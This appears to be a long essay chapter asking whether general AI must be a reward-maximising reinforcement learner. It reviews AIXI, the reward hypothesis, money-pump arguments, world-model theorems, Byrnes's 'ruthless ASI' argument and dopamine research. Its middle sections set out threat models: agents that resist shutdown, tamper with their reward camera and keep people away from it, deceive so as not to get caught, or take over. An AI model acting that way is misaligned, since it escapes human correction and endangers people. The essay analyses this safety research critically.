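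No computer can run AIXI. The basic problem, as *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* points out, is that there are infinitely many candidate worlds. Some programs also run forever without producing an output, and there is no general method for telling which ones. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right action, though no one would know when it had. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI isn't limit-computable, although a version that comes within a chosen margin of optimal is. Researchers have built much weaker approximations. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

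Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. This depends on the measure of intelligence he devised with Shane Legg, which is the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges that AIXI is the upper bound on this measure by definition. AIXI therefore can't show that intelligence requires maximising reward, because the measure already defines intelligence in terms of reward. Hutter also claimed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, across the class of all computable environments, this is true of *every* policy, including very stupid ones.

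AIXI's method of weighting programs, Solomonoff induction, is a predictor that doesn't need reward. If a forecaster who knew the true odds would make E errors on a sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E. A pretrained language model resembles this predictor much more than it resembles AIXI's planner. The theory describes a perfect predictor and a perfect agent built on top of it, but it doesn't imply that anyone who approximates the predictor must also build the agent.

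### Which goals fit into a reward

AIXI is built on the assumption that a goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is true, and intelligence is, as John McCarthy defined it, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving RL would be enough to solve AI.

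Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward that depends only on the latest experience can capture the goal if, and only if, the ranking obeys five axioms:

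- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
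- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

When all five hold, there is a utility u for histories with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return from the first section, except that the discount factor can vary from one experience to another. The proof checker Lean can verify a version of the proof.

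Ordinary goals can violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants the highest possible fares, provided the chance of an accident is at most 1%. A slow route earns 10 with no risk, and a fast route earns 20 with a 2% risk, so the slow route is better. If a coin flip decides whether the taxi drives or stays in the garage, the fast route has a 1% risk and earns 10 on average, against 5 for the slow route, so the fast route becomes better. This reversal violates independence. An engineer can fine the taxi for accidents, but then high enough fares would justify exceeding the owner's 1% limit.

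The fifth axiom rules out goals that depend on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks can't be captured by a reward that ignores earlier events. In one such task, the agent may take either of two actions in one place but must then take the other action in the next. No reward for the latest action alone can capture this, because the right choice depends on the previous one. A simple solution is to give the agent a memory and count its contents as part of the situation.

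*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises objections that are harder to overcome through engineering. David Abel had also worked on both of the earlier papers. Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of options, and some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice have no common scale. Independence also excludes some attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Abel and colleagues would keep reward, but they want researchers to notice what they give up by using it and to consider other ways of stating goals.

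Developers already make this sacrifice when they use the reward models described in the first section. These models assign each answer a single score, so they cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues suggest that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward "at least implicitly". This is the nearest thing in their paper to a claim that RL is necessary, but it depends heavily on the word "implicitly". An observer could describe such a system as maximising some reward, even though it may have learned without one and need not contain anything that represents one. The theorem concerns how people can write down goals, not what a network ends up pursuing after training on a reward.

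Abel and colleagues point out that RL has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. Anyone who predicts that AGI will be "an RL agent" is therefore using a term that the field hasn't precisely defined.

### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published *Reward is Enough*, a bolder claim that later fed into Silver and Sutton's research programme. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is to avoid hunger. To do this well it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and mislead other squirrels about its hiding places. They made the same kind of argument for one ability after another:

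- **Knowledge and learning.** A designer can't build in everything an agent will need in a rich environment, so it has to learn.
- **Perception.** Looking takes time and energy, and some mistakes cost more than others. Reward determines what is worth looking at.
- **Social intelligence.** Other agents are part of the environment, so it pays to predict and influence them.
- **Language.** Words are actions with consequences, and an agent can use them to get things done.
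- **Generalisation.** A long life keeps producing new situations.
- **Imitation.** Watching others is a cheap way to learn what works.
- **General intelligence.** An environment as varied as an animal's demands many goals in succession.

The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and positional play even though its only feedback was the result of each game.

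Each step has the same form: the ability helps to earn reward, so a good enough maximiser would have it. This is hard to deny, but it is of little practical use because it doesn't show whether any real training run would find the ability in a reasonable time. Silver's team offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. An agent rewarded only for avoiding hunger might eventually learn language, but in practice DQN failed to score any points in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

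A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputes the assumption that a single number is enough. Silver's team wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and treated methods with several rewards as solutions for special cases. The reply argues that those methods are the more general approach. The taxi example supports the reply, since no choice of weights reproduces the owner's limit on accidents. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* raises another doubt, about whether reward can produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour.

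The larger problem for forecasting is that even if reward is enough, something else might be enough as well. A year before "Reward is enough" was published, GPT-3 had already shown how much a system could learn from prediction. Silver's team discussed language models and doubted that prediction alone would give them the full range of linguistic abilities, but that was a conjecture about the limits of a rival method. The next section examines Byrnes's different case for such limits, which is based on the feats an AGI would have to perform.

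### The money pump

The four axioms other than temporal γ-indifference are much older than RL. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent satisfying them acts as if maximising expected utility, and Omohundro started from that result. The usual argument that an advanced AI would satisfy them is the money pump, in which an agent that breaks them loses money. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an informal introduction, opens with the question this argument is meant to answer, which is why an AI would care that a formula is popular with academics.

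Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent must choose where to host a website. It prefers Lisbon to Oslo, Dublin to Lisbon, and Oslo to Dublin, each strongly enough to pay £1 for a switch. The website starts in Oslo, and the agent has £100. A supplier offers Lisbon, then Dublin, then Oslo, for £1 each, and the agent accepts every offer. The website is now back in Oslo, the agent has £97, and the supplier can repeat the same offers.

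No assignment of utilities fits these preferences. They would require u(Lisbon) > u(Oslo), u(Dublin) > u(Lisbon) and u(Oslo) > u(Dublin), which together imply that Oslo's utility is greater than itself. According to this argument, if a capable AI won't let anyone exploit its preferences to drain its money, those preferences must fit a utility function, and it will act as if maximising expected utility.

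The philosopher Adam Bales divides this argument into three premises and rejects all of them. One is that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. Philosophers have built money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not continuity. At most, they have shown that an agent violating continuity will pay a penny to avoid a disaster however tiny its probability, which may be unwise but isn't a sure loss. The case for completeness is also disputed. Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

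Another premise is that a highly capable AI will avoid such losses. Bales questions this premise using the example of company boards. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board that decides by majority vote has cyclic preferences like the purchasing agent's. Boards face fierce competition and still decide by vote. A money pump works only if someone knows about the cycle, has the right goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Swindlers usually find it easier to lie, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against that.

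An AI also has reasons not to make its preferences consistent. Exact expected-utility reasoning over a detailed picture of the world takes an impractical amount of computation, and the effort of removing cycles could instead go into something like understanding finance better. An AI with cyclic preferences might not even want a consistent successor, because the successor would have to lose or reverse one of those preferences and might then spend money on something the original AI considers worse.

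Contrary to the last premise, knowing that an AI maximises expected utility doesn't by itself help to predict what it does, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Perhaps the purchasing agent prefers Lisbon on Monday, Dublin on Tuesday and Oslo on Wednesday, in which case its purchases matched its preferences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, noting that theorems of this type can assign beliefs and desires to a policy that picks actions at random.

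Bales accepts a weaker version of the argument, that competition probably pushes advanced AI some way towards consistent preferences, especially where people are likely to exploit it. This is plausible, and it applies as much to a language model run in a loop as to AlphaZero's successors. But the prediction is useful only with a further assumption about the AI's utility function, such as that it is simple or concerns the distant future, and that assumption doesn't follow from the axioms.

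Utility is not the same as reward, as Omohundro recognised. Even a successful money-pump argument would therefore show only that a general intelligence must be a consequentialist planner. Linking that conclusion to reinforcement learning would require a separate argument.

### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proved a result about what a capable agent must contain. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the longest sequence the agent can handle. The number δ measures its failures: its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state, anyone who can question the agent can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

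√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a 50% chance of happening, a perfect agent that handles 51 sub-goals is guaranteed to reveal the probability to within 0.1, and one that handles 5,001 is guaranteed to reveal it to within 0.01. An agent with half the best possible success rate must handle 101 sub-goals for the same guarantee of 0.1.

The proof gives an agent choices between two goals. For example, a robot that will try a stiff door 50 times might choose between having it open at most 20 times and having it open more than 20 times. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 20 shows where its choice switches, and so roughly how often the door opens. The agent can't choose this well unless its choices encode a probability, although it never reports one.

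The result assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees every state and can get from any state to any other. Real environments break most of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the method still worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average. Agents that care only about the next step are a real exception, and the paper includes a proof that they need no world model.

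The theorem does not involve reward. The environment has no reward function, the agent receives its goals as instructions, and the result holds however the agent was trained. A language model that learned entirely by imitation and could reliably follow long, varied instructions would need a world model just as MuZero does.

Richens and colleagues conclude that, since competent agents can't avoid learning a world model, developers have more reason to build one explicitly. That would favour the designs that LeCun and Byrnes expect. The opposite conclusion seems at least as reasonable, because developers may not need to add a world model if every competent agent learns one anyway. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. "World model" is a loose term too. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*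 (2026), people apply it to anything from video generators to ordinary policies.

### Power-seeking and reward takeover

The results that worry people most are about how agents behave. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what the best policy does for most possible reward functions. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, one that can choose between two states to stay in has 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

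Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. For every reward function that makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and another state gives a function that makes the other state best. So "off" is best for only about a quarter of reward functions, and with a hundred states, for about 1%. The theorems extend this counting argument to environments with the right symmetries. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid dying under most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's score.

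This needs several assumptions:

- The policy is optimal for its reward.
- The world has finitely many states and the agent sees all of them.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of shuffling rewards among states.
- For the result about being switched off, the agent weighs the distant future as heavily as the present.

Trained networks clearly fail to meet the first two assumptions. Language-model agents are far from optimal and see only the text in front of them. The third assumption describes developers poorly, since they choose rewards with some care, although Turner and colleagues reply that a reward without bad incentives may be hard to write. The fourth fits badly with training on separate tasks, where an episode ends when the work is done and the model loses nothing by stopping. Turner and colleagues acknowledged the main gap, warning that learned policies are rarely optimal and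 that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Turner's later regret about the theorems concerned this step from optimal policies to trained ones.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, considered an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Imagine a box that measures how well the world is going and displays a number, which a camera reads and passes to the agent as reward. The agent can't tell from its experience whether its goal is a high number on the box or a high number in the camera. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens. If the reward goes up, the camera was what mattered, and the agent now has a reason to control the camera and keep people away from it. The argument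 relies on six assumptions about an advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what experiments are worth.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended.
4. It can test the two readings of its reward cheaply.
5. It has enough kinds of action available that, if nothing in theory rules out taking control, it probably can.
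6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

Today's language models don't fit the description of the agent. The imagined agent treats reward as evidence about its goal and keeps updating on it, whereas REINFORCE and similar algorithms only use reward to adjust the network. The second assumption is also doubtful for current models, and pretraining may well violate the third, because a model that has read millions of human requests has a strong bias towards what people usually mean by them. An agent that kept learning from reward after its release and planned years ahead would fit better.

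Hutter has changed his view on whether an advanced agent would tamper with its reward. In the 2012 paper, he guessed that an AIXI robot loose in society would probably not hack its reward system, because it would die and lose future reward. In 2022, he and his colleagues concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in its reward, and their article for The Conversation warned that deploying one would probably be incompatible with human survival. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) had already described ways to design RL agents that have no incentive to tamper, so for Hutter the danger depends on how an RL agent is designed.

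The conclusion also depends on the kind of training. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. So two of the people most convinced that reward maximisers would take over don't think the conclusion applies to intelligence in general.

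### Training, construction and behaviour

| Question | Relevant results | What they support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The reward hypothesis, "Reward is Enough" | People can write many goals as rewards, and a perfect maximiser would need a wide range of abilities | Whether prediction or another method could produce the same abilities |
| Construction | The world-model theorem | Agents that are good at long, varied tasks encode how their world works | Whether they contain a planner or a value function, or use the model at all |
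| Behaviour | AIXI, the money pump, the power-seeking and reward-takeover results | Ideal agents with certain goals would seek power or control over their reward | How closely trained systems approach the ideal, and what their goals would be |

No result in the table shows that AGI must learn from reward or must want it. Only the world-model theorem applies however an agent was trained, and it doesn't involve reward. The results on behaviour are conditional, so their importance depends on how close further training brings real systems to consistent long-term planning.

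## The argument that imitating humans cannot lead to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes argues that we should expect a superintelligence to be a ruthless planner. He starts from what a superintelligence would have to do and considers how any machine could do it, without relying on theorems about ideal agents. He thinks the answer is bad news whether or not language models lead to superintelligence.

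### Four premises

The argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that builds up an innovative company over several years, or invents a new field of science, doesn't do so by luck. Random actions would almost never add up to a successful company, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice: consequentialist planning, in which the AI searches for actions that fulfil its desires about the future, and imitative learning from skilled humans.
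3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans have already recorded.
4. A system that gets its power from consequentialist planning will be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent it.

Superintelligence has to go far beyond human data, so by the second and third premises it requires consequentialist planning. Either language models will keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, in which case someone will eventually succeed with a new paradigm, or someone will change language models so that they make full use of such planning. Byrnes expects the new paradigm, but the fourth premise applies in both cases.

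Byrnes defends the fourth premise by arguing that a powerful search changes what a goal means in practice. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever makes happiness most probable, which could include drugging the human by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He doesn't object to this kind of search in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

He also agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless. They imitate people, and people mostly aren't ruthless either. So a critic can't refute him by pointing out that chatbots behave well.

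"Imitation" here means turning predictions directly into actions, as a language model does when it predicts the next token and then outputs it. Byrnes thinks humans can't learn this way. Someone who predicts a friend's next word predicts a sound, but saying the word requires commands to the throat muscles, and no simple mechanical process converts one into the other.

### The sealed box

Byrnes supports the third premise with a thought experiment. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore and no new data from outside. He asks whether, after running for the equivalent of thousands of years, they would have made scientific and technological progress comparable to humanity's.

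Humans have already passed a test like this. They developed language, mathematics and industry without anyone supplying training data, using brains with the same basic design as those of humans in Pleistocene Africa. Byrnes thinks language models of the present kind would fail.

A model in the box could write a discovery down and read it again later as part of its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Or some process could store the discovery by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Byrnes argues against relying on either method.

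### Learning with frozen weights

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before they release it. Anything the model infers after that exists only in the text it writes and in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text. Continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills after the main training, would have to happen in that text and those activations.

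In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating someone who has it. Consider a game-playing program like DQN, which improves through millions of small changes to its weights. Suppose developers train a second network to predict the program's moves at every stage, from beginner to expert, and then freeze the second network's weights. On an unfamiliar game, the first program improves through another few million updates. To keep imitating it, the second network has to compute the effect of those updates using its activations alone. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do this is to carry out the updates, which means running the original learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

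He makes the same point about people in a reply to a reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but not the way he changes in between. Training the model on the diaries of a thousand people who studied category theory would teach it the subject and all the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a completely different subject.

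Byrnes extends the claim to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the weights are also frozen once that training ends. However, researchers in a small field called algorithm distillation train networks on records of another program's learning and report that the networks then learn in a similar way without weight changes. Byrnes read three of their papers and thinks the idea doesn't really work.

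One commenter raised a more theoretical objection. Learning from context may approximate Bayesian inference, which is a completely general way of learning. Under Bayes's rule,

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

so the hypotheses that predicted the data well gain probability. Byrnes replied that inference of this kind can do only as well as its stock of hypotheses allows. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. AIXI avoids the problem by considering every computable world, but a frozen network can represent only some ideas, and Byrnes thinks those of a truly new field are far outside its range.

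### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's second thought experiment is one that a laboratory could carry out:

1. Train a new model on text from which someone has removed linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it.
2. Put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window.
3. Ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer, so that it has to build on their ideas.

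He firmly predicts failure, because almost every sentence in such a textbook connects one unfamiliar concept with another. The model has a single forward pass, one run through its layers, to understand enough of this to write a useful token. It then begins the next pass with the same weights, so the textbook is as obscure as before.

A human student would start out as lost as the model. After a few weeks, though, she could read a sentence that used to be gibberish, because studying has changed her brain. Byrnes thinks her notes are secondary. If she sent them back in time to herself on the first day, they would be one more textbook she couldn't understand. For the same reason, he doesn't think it would help to give the model the notes Arthur Cayley made while developing matrices in the 1800s.

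Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so he relied on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models struggle most with unusual private software whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but the spending is weak evidence for it. Putting many textbooks into the context costs money every time anyone uses the model, so companies would prefer to train the knowledge into the weights even if models could learn it well by reading.

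### The dispute about serial depth

The most useful criticism came from a commenter who thought Byrnes had underestimated what a model can do by writing text and then reading it back. They agreed that a language model is a stack of layers, each building on the results of the layers below. While the model is processing the 72nd token, its fourth layer can use the lowest layers' results for the 12th token, but not the seventh layer's. A model with 60 layers can therefore take at most 60 steps one after another in a single pass. Byrnes considers that too few to understand eigenvectors from scratch, because a reader first has to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, and so on.

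The commenter replied that writing removes the limit. The top layer's result determines the next token, and the bottom layer reads that token on the next pass. Over 1,000 tokens, the 60-layer model can take up to 60,000 steps in series. It could work out what a matrix is, write itself a clear explanation, and store the activations it computes while reading that explanation, so that later passes can use them. The commenter argued that, for the next pass, there isn't much difference in principle between new weights and new stored activations.

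Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations. He argued that anything the model writes only makes the textbook longer, and each pass must interpret it with the same weights and number of layers. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had not been trained on any linear algebra.

The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, that pretraining might never build the necessary circuits, and that RL could build them only inefficiently. But RL might teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers, to try several versions, and to notice when one isn't working. A third participant sided with Byrnes, but wondered what would happen if engineers let the first layer read the last layer's output for the previous token. If such a simple change would solve the problem, it isn't obvious why written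 text couldn't solve it too.

Part of the answer is how much information each token can carry. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits from the model's last layer back to its first, whereas the activations at a single layer consist of thousands of numbers. However, a model can write a great many tokens.

A model that writes to itself therefore has no strict limit on serial steps, but the number of new concepts it can relate in one pass is still limited. If relating one new concept to another took five layers, a 60-layer model could follow a chain of 12 new concepts in one pass, though nobody knows the real numbers. A good explanation could shorten the chain by using ideas the model already has. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle compute anything by writing, since it could simulate an ordinary computer step by step, but he doesn't count that as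 understanding. His argument makes it plausible that present models would be very inefficient at learning a whole field from notes, but it doesn't prove that they can't do it.

Byrnes's test may also be too demanding. The commenter pointed out that automating AI research might not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Statistics, deep learning and computer science already exist, and models learned them in training. If existing concepts still allow plenty of progress, a language model that fails the test could still help build a successor that passes it.

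### Changing the weights

If notes aren't enough, the models in the box need a way to update their weights and a way to choose what they train on. Training on their raw output won't improve them, because a model that samples tokens exactly in proportion to its own probabilities is already the best possible predictor of that output. With enough samples, training would leave the model unchanged.

If the sampling procedure favours likely tokens, training on the samples only makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose a model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and the procedure squares those numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%. A then makes up 69% of the samples. A second model that learns to match those samples, and is sampled in the same way, produces A 84% of the time. A third model, trained on the second's samples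 and sampled in the same way, produces A 96% of the time.

So the box needs a way to select which new ideas to keep. One option is to let a model think and then train it only on its conclusions. Byrnes thinks this might work a little, but the model would make mistakes, training would lock them in, and they would lead to more mistakes. For progress to continue indefinitely, he argues, the selection has to depend on which ideas and plans turn out to work. Over the centuries, the influence of human text would shrink until almost all of the models' knowledge came from this selection. Byrnes concludes that any box that worked would either contain ruthless agents from the beginning or create them along the way.

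Another commenter objected that humanity's progress over thousands of years didn't depend on learning within one lifetime. Each generation taught the next, which then started from a better position. In the same way, a million copies of one Claude model could each collect a week of experience, and developers could pretrain the next model on it. Byrnes replied that this is equivalent to updating one model's weights, and that errors would build up just as before. A further reply was that errors build up when nobody checks the output, and that agents that ran experiments or had people review their work would produce much better training material.

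Checking is easiest in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can do it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Lean checked an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes had already pointed out, in response to an earlier system that used Lean, that humans developed mathematics without any such program. His box does exclude such tools, but real AI systems aren't sealed in a box. They can check their work with Lean, laboratories and customers, and a company that wanted superintelligence would have no reason to take those away.

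### Whether there are only two explanations

Evolution produced eyes and wings without imitation or foresight. Byrnes limits his second premise to explanations that work in practice, and blind trial and error is usually far too slow to qualify. But computers can run trials quickly, and an economy of imitators can still improve if the successful firms grow and the others close.

Byrnes could call all of this consequentialism, since each process keeps what works. That would make the second premise easier to defend but the fourth harder. A laboratory selects by results when it keeps the theory that best predicts its measurements, and so does pretraining when it adjusts the weights to improve prediction. Neither procedure has desires about the future or a reason to lie to anyone. The argument for ruthlessness concerns a planner that searches for ways to get what it wants, and the sealed box shows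 only a need for selection by results. Byrnes might reply that something also has to decide which experiments to do, and that this takes planning. He may be right, but that is an additional step in the argument, and how dangerous the result would be depends partly on how much planning it takes.

An AI can also gain ability by learning from nature. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and it predicts shapes that no biochemist could work out unaided. Byrnes is asking how an AI finds good *actions*, and AlphaFold only makes predictions, so it isn't quite a counterexample. But a language model that had learned to act like a careful biologist could consult AlphaFold and achieve things no biologist had managed.

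Even text records more than what its authors were able to do. A table of results in a chemistry paper contains whatever the instruments measured. To predict those numbers before reading them, a model needs to know more chemistry than the authors did when they began the experiment, so pretraining pushes it towards that knowledge. The third premise is too strong if it means a text predictor can never know more than the people who wrote its data. It's more convincing as a claim about invention, where each new concept builds on others that are also new.

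### Human planning with human restraint

Byrnes accepts that humans plan by consequences and mostly aren't ruthless. He attributes their lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution gave them. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that a model imitating people doing long projects might learn both their way of inventing things and their scruples. Its discoveries would still depend on consequences, as human discoveries do, but it needn't be ruthless.

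The commenter proposed another box, filled with intelligent adults who can write but can't remember anything for longer than an hour. With obsessive note-taking and a lot of extra effort, they might still invent things. If so, a language model with a notebook might too. The comparison is imperfect because these people's brains would still change during each hour, which may be long enough to absorb a new idea from yesterday's notes. The serial-depth dispute is also about whether a frozen model can do the equivalent.

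Byrnes's point about dilution is the better answer to this proposal. In his account, a person's social instincts come from a reward function built into the brain, and forty years of studying physics don't overwrite it. A language model's restraint is stored in the same weights that further training changes. If a model kept learning long enough from results alone, its restraint might not survive.

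But developers wouldn't have to train on results alone. They could keep including examples of restraint, or discard discoveries made by dishonest means. No one has shown that this would work over a long period of open-ended learning, but Byrnes hasn't ruled it out. The commenter took the optimists' side partly for the sake of argument. Their own guess was that a language model with more RL and some change to its memory could probably invent things in the box, and that its developers would probably make it ruthless by accident.

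### Systems that already combine imitation and reward

The second premise is easiest to apply to a system with one source of ability, but today's leading models are trained with both prediction and reward. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that only pretraining is imitative, but maintains that abilities come almost entirely from that stage. He cites several papers that play down the contribution of RLVR. When a reader pressed him on this in March, he said that he didn't feel very strongly about it and hadn't defined "predominantly".

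If reward contributes little, Byrnes is right that the good behaviour of language models is no evidence about consequentialist planners. If it contributes a great deal, developers are already on the second of his two routes, and their models should become more ruthless as reward training increases. Researchers can look for that trend, although better safety training could hide it.

Both of Byrnes's explanations can also be true of a single action by one model, because imitation can teach planning. Human writing is full of people working out how to get what they want. Suppose a coding agent writes that it needs the tests to pass, compares two fixes and picks the one more likely to succeed. It has planned by considering consequences, and it may have learned to do so from the thousands of programmers whose reasoning it read.

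Byrnes could say that the agent's *power* still comes from imitation, since it plans only as well as people do. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the choice between the two explanations a matter of degree. If planning ability increased gradually, developers would also have a chance to notice ruthlessness while their models were still fairly weak. Byrnes doesn't expect a gradual increase, because he expects the dangerous system to come from a different paradigm and have a different disposition.

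### Byrnes's position in December 2026

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would never reach superintelligence, and his general view has changed very little. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) describes the main threat as the same one he has worried about since 2019, copying the description from the previous year's edition "with minor updates". He still holds that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. The December 2025 edition adds that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, leading to AGI and superintelligence.

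He made some smaller revisions earlier in 2026. He used to say that language models would plateau, but withdrew the word because it suggests that they will stop improving altogether. He noted that chess programs are still getting better at chess without getting better at anything else. He now says that language models will remain weaker than the human brain in particular respects, above all in building new concepts on other new concepts. He also admitted that the abilities of recent models would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to predict them.

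After the March discussion he conceded that he had been a bit sloppy in moving between several claims, and he separated them into three questions. The first is whether language models run mainly on imitation. The second is whether frozen weights can support continual learning, and his answer to that doesn't depend on how much reward training a model has had. The third is whether language models could keep improving by training on their own discoveries. He thinks they couldn't, but accepts that such training would at least count as real continual learning.

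Byrnes is less sure what language models can do without passing his tests. He thinks they couldn't wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, but he has no strong opinion on whether taking over the world requires the kind of invention they lack, and he encourages others to work on making them safe. He also guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language, and put none of it on the internet, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would be worse at using it than he would.

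## Evidence from the human brain

Byrnes thinks every human brain runs a learning algorithm more powerful than the language model. Before AI, the brain was the only known general intelligence, so it matters how closely it resembles a reinforcement learning (RL) agent. The best evidence for a resemblance comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger.

### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

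The learning rule in the first section nudges each value estimate in proportion to

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This quantity is the temporal-difference (TD) error. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new situation, then subtracts the value of the old one. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. If γ is 1, learning raises the value of the light from 0 to 1, while the value of waiting stays near 0 because the animal can't predict when the light will come on.

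| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, but no juice comes | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys, and the recordings match every row of the table. A monkey received fruit juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

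The match is a little less surprising than it looks, because Sutton and Andrew Barto had based TD learning partly on data about animal learning. But those data were about behaviour, and the algorithm later fit the firing of individual cells.

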